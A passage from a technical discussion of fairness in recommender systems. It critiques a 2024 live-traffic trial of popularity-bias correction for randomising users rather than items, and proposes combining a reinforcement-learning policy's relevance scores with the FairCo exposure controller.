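Live tests of fairness to items are possible, however. *Bypassing the Popularity Bias* (2024) used randomised trials on live traffic to test a method for promoting less popular items, though it doesn't present the method as reinforcement learning. The trials measured the exposure of the least popular half of the catalogue and the share of treated items that reached a minimum exposure. But they assigned users, not items, to the two versions of the recommender, so an item can gain exposure from both. This makes it hard to attribute later changes in the item's popularity to either version.

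Until such evidence exists for reinforcement learning, a platform could take relevance scores from the learned policy and leave the exposure target to a controller such as FairCo. The result about FairCo's average gap holds even if the scores are inaccurate, as long as the theorem's conditions are met. The platform would need to train the policy with the controller in place, because otherwise the policy would learn from lists that users never see.
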